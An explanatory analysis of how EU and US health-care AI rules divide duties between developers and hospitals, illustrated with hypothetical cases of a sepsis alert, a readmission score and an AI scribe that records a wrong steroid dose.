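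The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. Its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July as the last day for comments. A compliance company's blog post, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), said a final text was due by the end of the year, but an earlier law-firm briefing, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), had found no formal timetable. The guidelines still appear to be a draft in December 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to use it as a starting point.

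### Which health and care uses are covered?

In the European Commission's reading, an AI system that a council uses to rank people for limited home-care hours is high-risk because the ranking affects who gets care. Systems that recommend who should receive unemployment benefit, or flag sickness-benefit claims for a fraud check, are also high-risk when an authority uses them. AI that finds people who may need preventive care is outside the high-risk list, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. It becomes high-risk if it also checks whether each person is eligible for a screening test.

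Software that sorts emergency calls by urgency is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that assesses how urgently someone in a mental-health crisis needs help. Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, nor is hospital software that books appointments or estimates healing times for planning beds.

AI that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk whether or not it makes a clinical assessment, but the assessment affects when the duties start and who checks compliance. If the software makes one, it is probably a medical device, in which case a notified body will usually examine it and the duties start in August 2028. If it doesn't, it falls under Annex III, so the duties start in December 2027 and the provider checks its own compliance.

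AI that assesses applicants or sets premiums for health insurance is high-risk, and the Commission's draft extends this to private long-term care insurance. AI that handles claims is not high-risk, even if it determines whether a claim is valid or how much the insurer should pay. The Commission reasons that Annex III mentions only risk assessment and pricing, and that claims handling is neither, though it concedes that the outcome "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance". A separate entry in Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse healthcare, so the same software could be high-risk when an insurer acts on behalf of the state and unregulated by this part of the Act when it doesn't.

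The exemption for minor tasks also depends on how people use the tool. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for officials who decide on healthcare benefits, because the officials must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if the summary leaves out a diagnosis and a busy official reads nothing else, the tool has influenced the decision. The provider will have classified the tool before anyone can see how officials use it.

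### The two lists of duties

The table sets out the main duties for high-risk systems. The deployer's duties come from Article 26 unless the table names another article.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risk throughout the system's life and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable (Article 9). | Uses the system according to the instructions. Some deployers must also assess its impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). |
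| Data | Trains and tests the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10). | Makes sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. |
| Information | Writes technical documentation for regulators (Article 11) and instructions for deployers, with accuracy figures and known hazards (Articles 13 and 15). | As an employer, tells affected workers and their representatives before using the system. For Annex III systems, tells people when AI makes or assists decisions about them. |
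| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14). | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging (Article 12) and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months. |
| Checks before use | Runs a quality-management system (Article 17) and completes a conformity assessment (Article 43). | If it is a public authority, refuses to use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't. |
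| Monitoring | Collects evidence from use (Article 72), corrects or withdraws faulty systems (Article 20) and reports serious incidents (Article 73). | Monitors the system as the instructions describe. Suspends it and notifies the provider and regulator if it may be dangerous. Reports serious incidents. |

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider carries it out alone for every Annex III use in health and social care, so a council that buys software to allocate home care relies on the seller's own declaration. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert is better placed because a notified body will have examined the product.

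Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. It must then send the results to the regulator. The duty covers only Annex III systems, so a council must assess its home-care software, but a hospital need not assess a sepsis alert that is high-risk as a medical device. The Act also doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about the alert, because that duty is limited to Annex III systems too.

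Even where Article 27 applies, it sets no level of predicted harm above which a system can't be deployed. A council could predict that its software will give too few hours of care to people with dementia, describe a complaints procedure, notify the regulator and go ahead. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might stop it. The assessment is mainly useful as a written prediction that a journalist or a court may later be able to compare with what happened.

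The 2026 amendment also softened a duty towards staff that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who operate AI for them. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty to assign oversight to competent, trained people remains, although the Act doesn't specify how much training they need.

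### One residual risk, from the provider's file to the ward

Suppose the provider of the sepsis alert discovers that old blood results make the alert less accurate. It catches 82% of sepsis cases when the latest result is recent, but only 62% when it is more than six hours old. In the provider's test data, 10% of the patients with sepsis had old results, so the overall sensitivity was 80%, which is the figure the provider advertises.

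Article 9 puts design changes first, so the provider makes the screen show how old each lab result is. The provider can't make a hospital's laboratory work faster, so some risk remains. It judges that risk acceptable and records the judgment in its file.

Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes local problems such as a shortage of night nurses at one hospital.

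The provider then describes the risk in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that affect it, and the oversight measures, including any that the provider has left to the deployer under Article 14. The provider writes that accuracy falls when a patient's blood results are more than six hours old, and that nurses should then continue their normal observations and request a new test.

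The laboratory runs a reduced service at night, so 40% of the hospital's sepsis patients have old results. The alert's sensitivity there is 74%, although the software has no fault and the provider's figures are accurate. The alert therefore misses 13 of the 50 monthly cases, not the 10 the provider's figures suggest, and would almost certainly fail the hospital's own requirement of 75%.

Article 26 doesn't clearly require the hospital to find this out before going live. The hospital must follow the instructions, but it has no duty to validate the alert locally or reassess the residual risk for its own patients. It must ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative". A regulator could argue that a ten-hour-old blood result is neither, though the Act doesn't mention timeliness. The hospital must also monitor the alert "on the basis of the instructions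 for use", so if the instructions give no threshold, it can monitor without one.

If the hospital runs a silent trial anyway and gets 74%, its duties increase. A deployer with reason to think that a system may endanger health, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. The Act sets no numerical threshold for such a danger, so the hospital would have to decide whether three extra missed cases a month qualify.

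The last control against this risk on the ward is a written instruction. A night nurse is supposed to notice how old a result is and ask for another test, even though the alert has not flagged the patient. The Act leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, and there is separate evidence on whether people in the nurse's position can do what oversight rules expect. The hospital could rely less on the nurse by asking for the figures behind the 80% before it signs the contract and comparing them with its own laboratory's turnaround times.

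### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer in three situations. The first is when the deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is when it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The third is when it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a council would take on the provider's duties if it bought a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and then set it up to rank applicants for home care.

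A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the provider built a sensitivity setting into the sepsis alert and assessed the whole range, the hospital can probably adjust it freely. If the hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data and the provider did not plan for that, the hospital may take on all of the provider's duties. This could discourage hospitals from adapting a product to their patients, even when doing so would make it safer.

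A hospital that uses the alert on the wrong patients, for example by switching it on in the maternity unit contrary to the instructions, has broken its duty to follow those instructions. But it probably hasn't become responsible for the provider's file, because it hasn't altered the software and the alert was already high-risk.

Once the duties move to a new provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider with documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But it doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The council with the chatbot could then have to document the training data of a model whose internals it has never seen. In practice it couldn't comply, so it would be sensible not to use the chatbot for that purpose.

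### Overlap with medical-device law

Medical device manufacturers already manage risk, write instructions, keep technical files and investigate incidents. The AI Act also covers matters that device law treats lightly or not at all, such as training data quality and effects on fundamental rights. Providers may combine the two sets of documents, and the notified body that assesses the device also assesses its compliance with the AI Act.

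Under the new Article 2(13) of the amended Act, the Commission can limit specific provider duties for products such as medical devices where the sector's own law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the systems and duties concerned by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start. In December 2025 it had proposed a broader change, moving medical devices into the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly.

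Removing duplicate paperwork does not harm patients, but it is hard to decide what counts as a duplicate. Device law requires a manufacturer to show that a sepsis alert is safe and performs as claimed, but a regulator could accept that evidence without asking how well the alert works for each ethnic group. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers can't be sure which duties to prepare for. Hospitals can be a little more certain, because the Commission's new power does not extend to Article 26 and their list of duties will stay the same.

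### Standards, guidelines and the postponement

Under EU law, following a harmonised standard can give a company a presumption of compliance, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The two most relevant standards here are prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. prEN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025. Both are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates, so neither gives a presumption of compliance.

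The European Commission has also not yet issued guidance on the duties themselves. When it published its classification guidelines in May 2026, it was still planning guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers, and was preparing another set on Article 25. A hospital that wants to know whether retraining an alert is a substantial modification can rely only on the Act's definition.

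These gaps are the best argument for the postponement. Under the original dates, providers would have had to show "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" residual risk from August 2026 without an official standard for either. Large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret the terms, while small ones might have left the market. Hospitals would have received instructions for use based on many different interpretations of the same article. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the guidance industry had asked for arrived in the same week as the postponement, which was sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I.

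The delay leaves people who are subject to these systems with less protection. Until December 2027, the Act does not require a council that uses AI to ration home care to keep logs, oversee the system or tell applicants about it, although data-protection and equality law still apply.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but those for private organisations have no such deadline. A private insurer that installs pricing software in November 2027 could run it for years without these duties. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to systems sold during the additional sixteen months. Providers now have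 a reason to sell early and then avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make their products safer.

The case for delay is also weaker for deployers than for providers, because deployers can meet some of their duties without a European standard. A hospital can keep logs for six months, and a council can tell applicants that it uses AI. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed the ones that had to wait, such as following instructions that providers hadn't yet written.

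### Are two roles enough?

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* that the boundary between provider and deployer is rarely clear in practice. Organisations adapt systems after delivery, some act as both developer and user, and the documents may not match what staff do. The paper cites the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who argued that separate roles fit poorly with shared responsibility and with systems that keep changing. Their critique concerned the 2021 draft of the Act, before legislators added the fundamental rights assessment, but the final law keeps the same basic division.

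A hospital's sepsis alert could easily involve more than two organisations. One company might build the model, another might make the patient-record software that displays its alerts, and a contractor might run the laboratory. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The hospital isn't a party to that agreement and may never see it.

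Brännström and colleagues suggest mapping how information moves through the whole decision, including the steps people carry out. They tried this on a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation, examining both the vendor's system and the employer's hiring process. A map of the invented hospital would run from the blood sample to the laboratory, the alert, the nurse and the doctor, much like STPA's control diagrams. It would show the late results, whereas the provider's file and the hospital's procedures each cover only part of the path.

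Even so, the researchers accept that providers and deployers do differ in access, expertise and control. A regulator can also see from separate lists of duties which organisation to pursue. If five organisations shared one duty to keep the alert safe, each could blame the other four. The joint responsibility that NIST recommends carries this risk.

The hospital missed the late blood results because the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to test the alert with that laboratory, on those wards, before nurses start to rely on it. Adding a third role alongside provider and deployer would not have caught them. Legislators could fix the gap while keeping the two existing roles, by requiring deployers to validate systems locally and providers to supply what deployers need to do so.

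## Who carries the duties in US health care, where most frameworks are voluntary?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU AI Act. Several bodies of law each cover part of a hospital's use of AI, and voluntary guidance covers some of the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces a civil-rights rule on clinical algorithms. One of its offices, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for health-record software. Some states have added their own laws.

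Suppose the invented hospital is in Texas. Besides the sepsis alert, it uses a readmission score, which estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Both tools came with its health-record software.

| Layer | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Developers of software that counts as a medical device. | Meet the FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness, and report serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too. |
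| Section 1557 | Organisations that receive federal health money, including nearly all hospitals. | Make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. |
| ONC certification | Developers that want a federal certificate for their record software. | Until 28 December 2026, show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, and manage its risks. After that date, neither. |
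| State law | Depends on the state. In Texas, mainly hospitals and doctors. | In Texas, tell patients about AI used in their care. |
| NIST, Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody. | Follow as much of it as they choose. |

### Which decision-support software does the FDA regulate?

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, so software for patients and caregivers generally remains a device, according to the CITI Program's overview of the rules. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a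 recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions but is not binding. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, and Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*, reports a further revision on 29 January. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's summary, gives the rule of thumb that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate.

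The hypothetical sepsis alert fails that test. According to DocNotes' *clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the guidance, software that detects sepsis, strokes or other acute conditions from real-time data is still a device, while drug-interaction checks and calculators of long-term risk can fall outside the definition. The readmission score uses ordinary records and nobody has to act on it within minutes, so it probably falls outside the definition too, as long as it shows the doctor why a patient scored high.

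Commentators disagree about how much the new guidance changed. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), found no fundamental shift because the agency kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. For a sepsis alert, Covington is right that little has changed. But the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. In 2022, it expected such software to offer a choice. DocNotes therefore has a point when it describes a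 meaningful expansion of what developers can sell without FDA oversight.

The boundary also depends on the quality of the software's explanations, which DocNotes expects to vary. The developer is the first to judge whether its own product qualifies. Unlike a provider that claims an exemption under the EU AI Act, the developer doesn't have to tell the regulator anything.

Enforcement has also been looser than the guidance suggests. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model without FDA authorisation, and the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, only in April 2024. A hospital has to ask the developer for the authorisation, because a sepsis alert that counts as a device under the guidance may not have been through FDA review.

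Device law gives the hospital few duties. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report this to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to test the alert on its own patients. The reporting duty also doesn't cover software outside the device definition, so nobody has to tell the FDA if a doctor sends a patient home because of a faulty readmission score and the patient dies.

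### What are "reasonable efforts" against discrimination?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a machine-learning model to a paper flowchart, whether or not the FDA regards it as a device.

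Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The hypothetical sepsis alert uses patients' ages, so the hospital has to identify it. The hospital may keep using the alert, since age does affect the risk of sepsis, but it has to consider whether the alert treats older or younger patients unfairly.

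HHS set no numeric threshold or required test for "reasonable efforts." In explaining the rule, it said it may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic with no analysts, which is fair to the clinic but gives its patients less protection.

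The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not their results. Suppose a different alert uses none of the protected characteristics but catches 80% of sepsis cases among white patients and only 65% among Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the difference. An alert that missed half of all cases in every group would perform badly but raise no issue under Section 1557.

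The rule applies to whoever uses the tool in care, and to a developer only if the developer itself receives federal health money. A hospital usually needs the developer's cooperation to find out which variables a commercial model uses. ONC had this in mind when it wrote its own rule on predictive tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) describes the information that developers had to supply under that rule as helping clinicians meet the nondiscrimination requirement.

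### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

ONC certification is voluntary for developers, but few can do without it. Hospitals must use certified record software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, and Medicare pays them less if they don't meet the program's requirements. ASTP/ONC (2025), as ONC was then called, cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified software. The agency can therefore affect nearly every hospital in the country by changing the conditions for certification, without regulating hospitals directly.

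It used this power in a rule called HTI-1, completed in December 2023. The parts on decision support took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). From then on, a developer of certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes", a set of facts that people in the industry compared to a nutrition label or called a "model card".

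The attributes included who had developed the tool, who had paid for it, its purpose, the patients and users it was meant for, and uses the developer advised against. Developers had to describe the training data and state whether the tool used characteristics such as race or age. They also had to explain how they had tested the tool for accuracy and fairness, report the results, and say how they planned to monitor and update it. For the invented sepsis alert, the hospital would have found the 80% sensitivity among these attributes, along with a description of the patients on whom it was measured.

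The rule set no minimum for any of this, so a developer could report a sensitivity of 40% and keep its certificate. For some attributes, including external validation (testing by outsiders), a developer that had no information could comply by saying that none was available. A hospital's buyers can still learn something from that answer.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. They had to analyse what could go wrong if a tool lacked validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security or privacy, and then reduce those risks. The list closely resembles NIST's description of a trustworthy system, so for some developers HTI-1 turned voluntary ideas into a condition of certification. Developers also had to disclose their risk management publicly, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. (HIMSS is a membership organisation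 for health information technology.)

Many tools were outside the rule. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide to the requirements, limits the duty to tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified product, whether the developer or another company built them. If the hospital had bought its sepsis alert separately and connected it to the record software itself, the software would have needed a place to store the 31 attributes, but nobody would have had to fill them in. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a chapter of guidance for academic hospitals, says that hospitals had to document models they built themselves, but this is hard to reconcile with ONC's wording.

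### Why did ONC remove the requirement?

On 29 December 2025, not quite a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to drop the attributes as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The proposed rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

Part of the reason was political. ASTP/ONC pointed out that HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and the risks of AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agency also reported that developers had complained about the cost of meeting HTI-1's requirement that their software support predictive tools using any item in a national list of standard health data. The list includes patients' phone numbers, which few predictive tools would need. The complaint is sensible,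 but ONC could have addressed it by shortening the list and keeping the attributes. According to Reed Smith, the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). The rule is much narrower than the proposal and stops short of the sweeping overhaul the agency first planned (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But the agency kept its proposed cuts to the requirements for predictive tools. Pennic lists three deletions: the display of source attributes, the risk-management requirement, and the developer's duty to keep both up to date.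 The deletions take effect on 28 December 2026, when the risk-management requirement will have been in force for just under two years.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, gives three reasons for the agency's decision: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

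Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on this part of the rule opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. They said that nurses on shift were never likely to study a model's training data, but that hospital teams needed the information to buy and approve tools and to investigate when something goes wrong. Earlier accounts of HTI-1 support this argument. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from the health-information professionals' association AHIMA, describes the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* lists them as a required item on its checklist for new clinical AI tools.

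The commenters have the better argument on this point. Doctors' low use of the display at the bedside would justify removing it from their screens, but developers could still have sent the same facts to the hospital's AI committee.

The cost argument is difficult to assess. HHS puts the savings at $1.55 billion, but Pennic's breakdown shows that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely across the whole rule. The breakdown doesn't give the cost of the attributes alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes but gave no figure for the change to the attributes.

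The FDA covers the sepsis alert, at least formally, but probably not the readmission score. The nondiscrimination rule doesn't address the score's accuracy, and it places its duties on the hospital. ONC had expected the hospital to rely partly on the information that ONC no longer requires.

ONC could fairly reply that nobody has shown that the attributes made any patient safer. But developers could leave some of the most important ones blank, and the agency removed the attributes after less than two years in force, which left little time to collect evidence of benefit.

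### What does a hospital now have to ask for?

After 28 December, a hospital will get this information about a tool outside the FDA's scope only if the developer volunteers it or the contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. It also warns that federal rules will no longer require the developer to monitor a predictive tool's performance after deployment.

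The old list is a good start, but the invented hospital needs more. Under HTI-1, it would have received the alert's overall accuracy but might not have seen the drop in sensitivity when blood results were old. It should ask for results broken down by the conditions that vary on its own wards. It also needs permission and technical help to run the alert silently before launch, access to the alert logs, and enough notice of any model change to test it. The contract has to include the 75% sensitivity threshold if the hospital wants the developer to fix a tool that falls below it.

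A large hospital group can probably get most of this. A rural hospital with one realistic choice of record software has much less bargaining power and is less likely to employ anyone who could interpret the answers. HTI-1 gave both hospitals the same information for free. This is probably the most important practical loss from HTI-5, because the hospitals least able to replace the label need it most.

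### State law in Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but its duties never applied. They were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original act divided duties in much the same way as the EU AI Act. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and tell deployers about a system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them, and offer an appeal if the decision was adverse. The replacement keeps the developer's duty to inform the deployer. Deployers must still notify people, explain adverse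 decisions and offer human review, but they no longer have to run a risk-management programme or assess impact every year. The remaining duties mostly help people after a bad decision, since legislators dropped the two that might have led deployers to find faults beforehand.

Colorado's law concerns decisions such as whether someone gets a health service and what they pay for it. It would suit software that rations home care but is a poor fit for a sepsis alert, which only prompts a nurse to check on a patient.

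The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has applied since January 2026, bans developers and deployers from building or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. Its health care duty falls on the deployer. A hospital or doctor who uses AI in a patient's care must tell the patient no later than the day the care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Another Texas law, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to disclose that they use it.

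If the hypothetical hospital is in Texas, it has to tell patients about the sepsis alert, but state law doesn't require the developer to tell the hospital how often the alert is wrong. A patient who learns that the hospital uses AI can do little except ask questions that the hospital may be unable to answer.

State laws may also be short-lived. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit gives legislators another reason to write narrow laws. A hospital group that works in several states ends up with different notices and forms, which contain little about how well a tool has to perform.

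### What can voluntary guidance do?

The most relevant guidance for American hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In September 2025 they published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. In May 2026 CHAI published playbooks to help organisations apply such guidance.

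CHAI's guidance is closer to a hospital's work than the NIST framework is. It addresses the deployer directly and recommends that hospitals ask developers how they tested a tool, check whether it suits local patients, and keep monitoring it after launch. A hospital that followed all these recommendations would probably have noticed that its laboratory's slow night service was weakening the sepsis alert. But the guidance leaves the thresholds to the hospital, as the NIST framework does. Some of CHAI's members also sell products the guidance covers, which gives them useful knowledge but also a reason to prefer requirements they can easily meet.

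Accreditation could give the guidance more force. A hospital accredited by the Joint Commission can qualify for Medicare payments without a separate routine government inspection, so hospitals take its standards seriously. The AI guidance is not one of those standards, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The Joint Commission could change this by moving some of the text into its accreditation manual, starting with local validation, which an inspector can check by asking to see the results. Its existing standards on quality and patient safety already apply whether or not a ward uses AI.

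Following a framework can also help an organisation in court. The Texas act offers a defence to an organisation that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Colorado's original act had a similar defence, which mentioned both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. The Texas defence applies only when the state's attorney general enforces the act, so it wouldn't protect a hospital from a negligence claim by a patient whose sepsis its staff had missed.

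In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the hospital took reasonable care, and courts have long accepted voluntary standards as evidence of what that means. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young football player lost his leg after staff failed to deal with a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws, along with state regulations, in deciding whether it had been negligent. A patient's lawyer could use the Joint Commission's AI guidance in the same way, to argue that a careful hospital would have monitored its sepsis alert.

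Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be negligent for skipping an inexpensive silent trial even if most hospitals skip it too. The AI guidance is too new for anyone to know how much weight judges and juries will give it.

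A hospital's lawyers may see a risk in going further than the guidance does. If the invented hospital writes down that it will switch off the alert when it flags fewer than 225 of the latest 300 cases, and then leaves it running at 210, a patient's lawyer will show the jury the hospital's own rule. A vague policy is harder to break, so hospitals have a reason to adopt a framework's language without the numbers that would make it useful. The legal risk is real, but a hospital that never measured its alert would also have to explain that to a jury, and its patients would be worse off in the meantime.

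Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a requirement. To sue, a patient has to know that an alert existed, that it failed and that the failure caused harm. The failure won't appear in the patient's notes unless someone checks the logs, and no federal rule requires the hospital to check them.

The law doesn't require anyone to provide several of the most basic safeguards. No national rule requires a hospital to test a predictive tool on its own patients before relying on it, to measure the tool's accuracy afterwards, or to name someone with the power to switch it off. The FDA asks the developer of a sepsis alert for evidence that it works, but that evidence can come from other hospitals. After 28 December, no federal rule will require the developer of the readmission score to tell the hospital how accurate it is. The hypothetical hospital could tell its patients that it uses AI, make reasonable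 efforts to prevent discrimination, and still use the score for years without finding out whether it predicts readmissions.

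## On what principle should duties be divided?

The EU AI Act and the mixture of American rules both leave gaps between what the developer must do and what the hospital must do. Filling those gaps in a law, a safety standard or a purchase contract requires a principle for deciding who does what. The four main options are to assign duties to whoever controls the risk, whoever has the information about it, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or the professional who signs off the result.

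### One wrong dose

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Suppose the invented hospital is now in England, and one of its rheumatologists tells a patient with diabetes to take 15 milligrams a day of prednisolone, a steroid. The scribe writes 50. The doctor signs the note at the end of a crowded clinic without noticing the error, and the patient's GP prescribes from it. Two weeks later the patient is in hospital with dangerously high blood sugar. If the scribe gets a dose wrong in one note in 2,000, and the hospital's doctors use it for 300,000 notes a year, about 150 notes a year will contain a wrong dose.

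If duties follow control, all three parties have duties. The developer controls the model and the layout of the draft. The hospital controls the microphones, the settings and the length of appointments. The doctor controls whether the note enters the record. However, she may have the authority to correct a note but not the time to read it properly, and the hospital decides how much time she gets.

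The doctor and the developer also have different information. Only the doctor knows that she meant 15. But she writes perhaps 3,000 notes a year, so she will see one or two wrong doses and can't tell whether that is unusual. A developer that collects corrections from many hospitals can discover that its software confuses "fifteen" with "fifty". If duties depend on what each party can know, the doctor should check each of her notes, and the developer should look for patterns and tell its customers. The weakness of this principle is that a developer could escape its duty by not collecting corrections.

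The third principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds a note, which adds up to 2,500 hours of doctors' time a year. The developer could instead highlight every dose and link it to the matching few seconds of the recording. If this costs £200,000 to build and 50 hospitals use the scribe, each hospital's share is £4,000. If 40% of notes contain a dose and confirming it takes five seconds, doctors spend about 170 hours a year on checks. The cheapest arrangement is therefore for the developer to change the software and the doctor to make a short check.

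Counting the doctors' time is the most useful part of this exercise, because those 2,500 hours don't appear in any budget and a hospital can easily treat them as free. But cost can't be the only test for assigning a duty. The patient also heard the doctor say "fifteen" and could have compared it with the label on the box with almost no effort, yet few people would conclude that the duty belongs to her.

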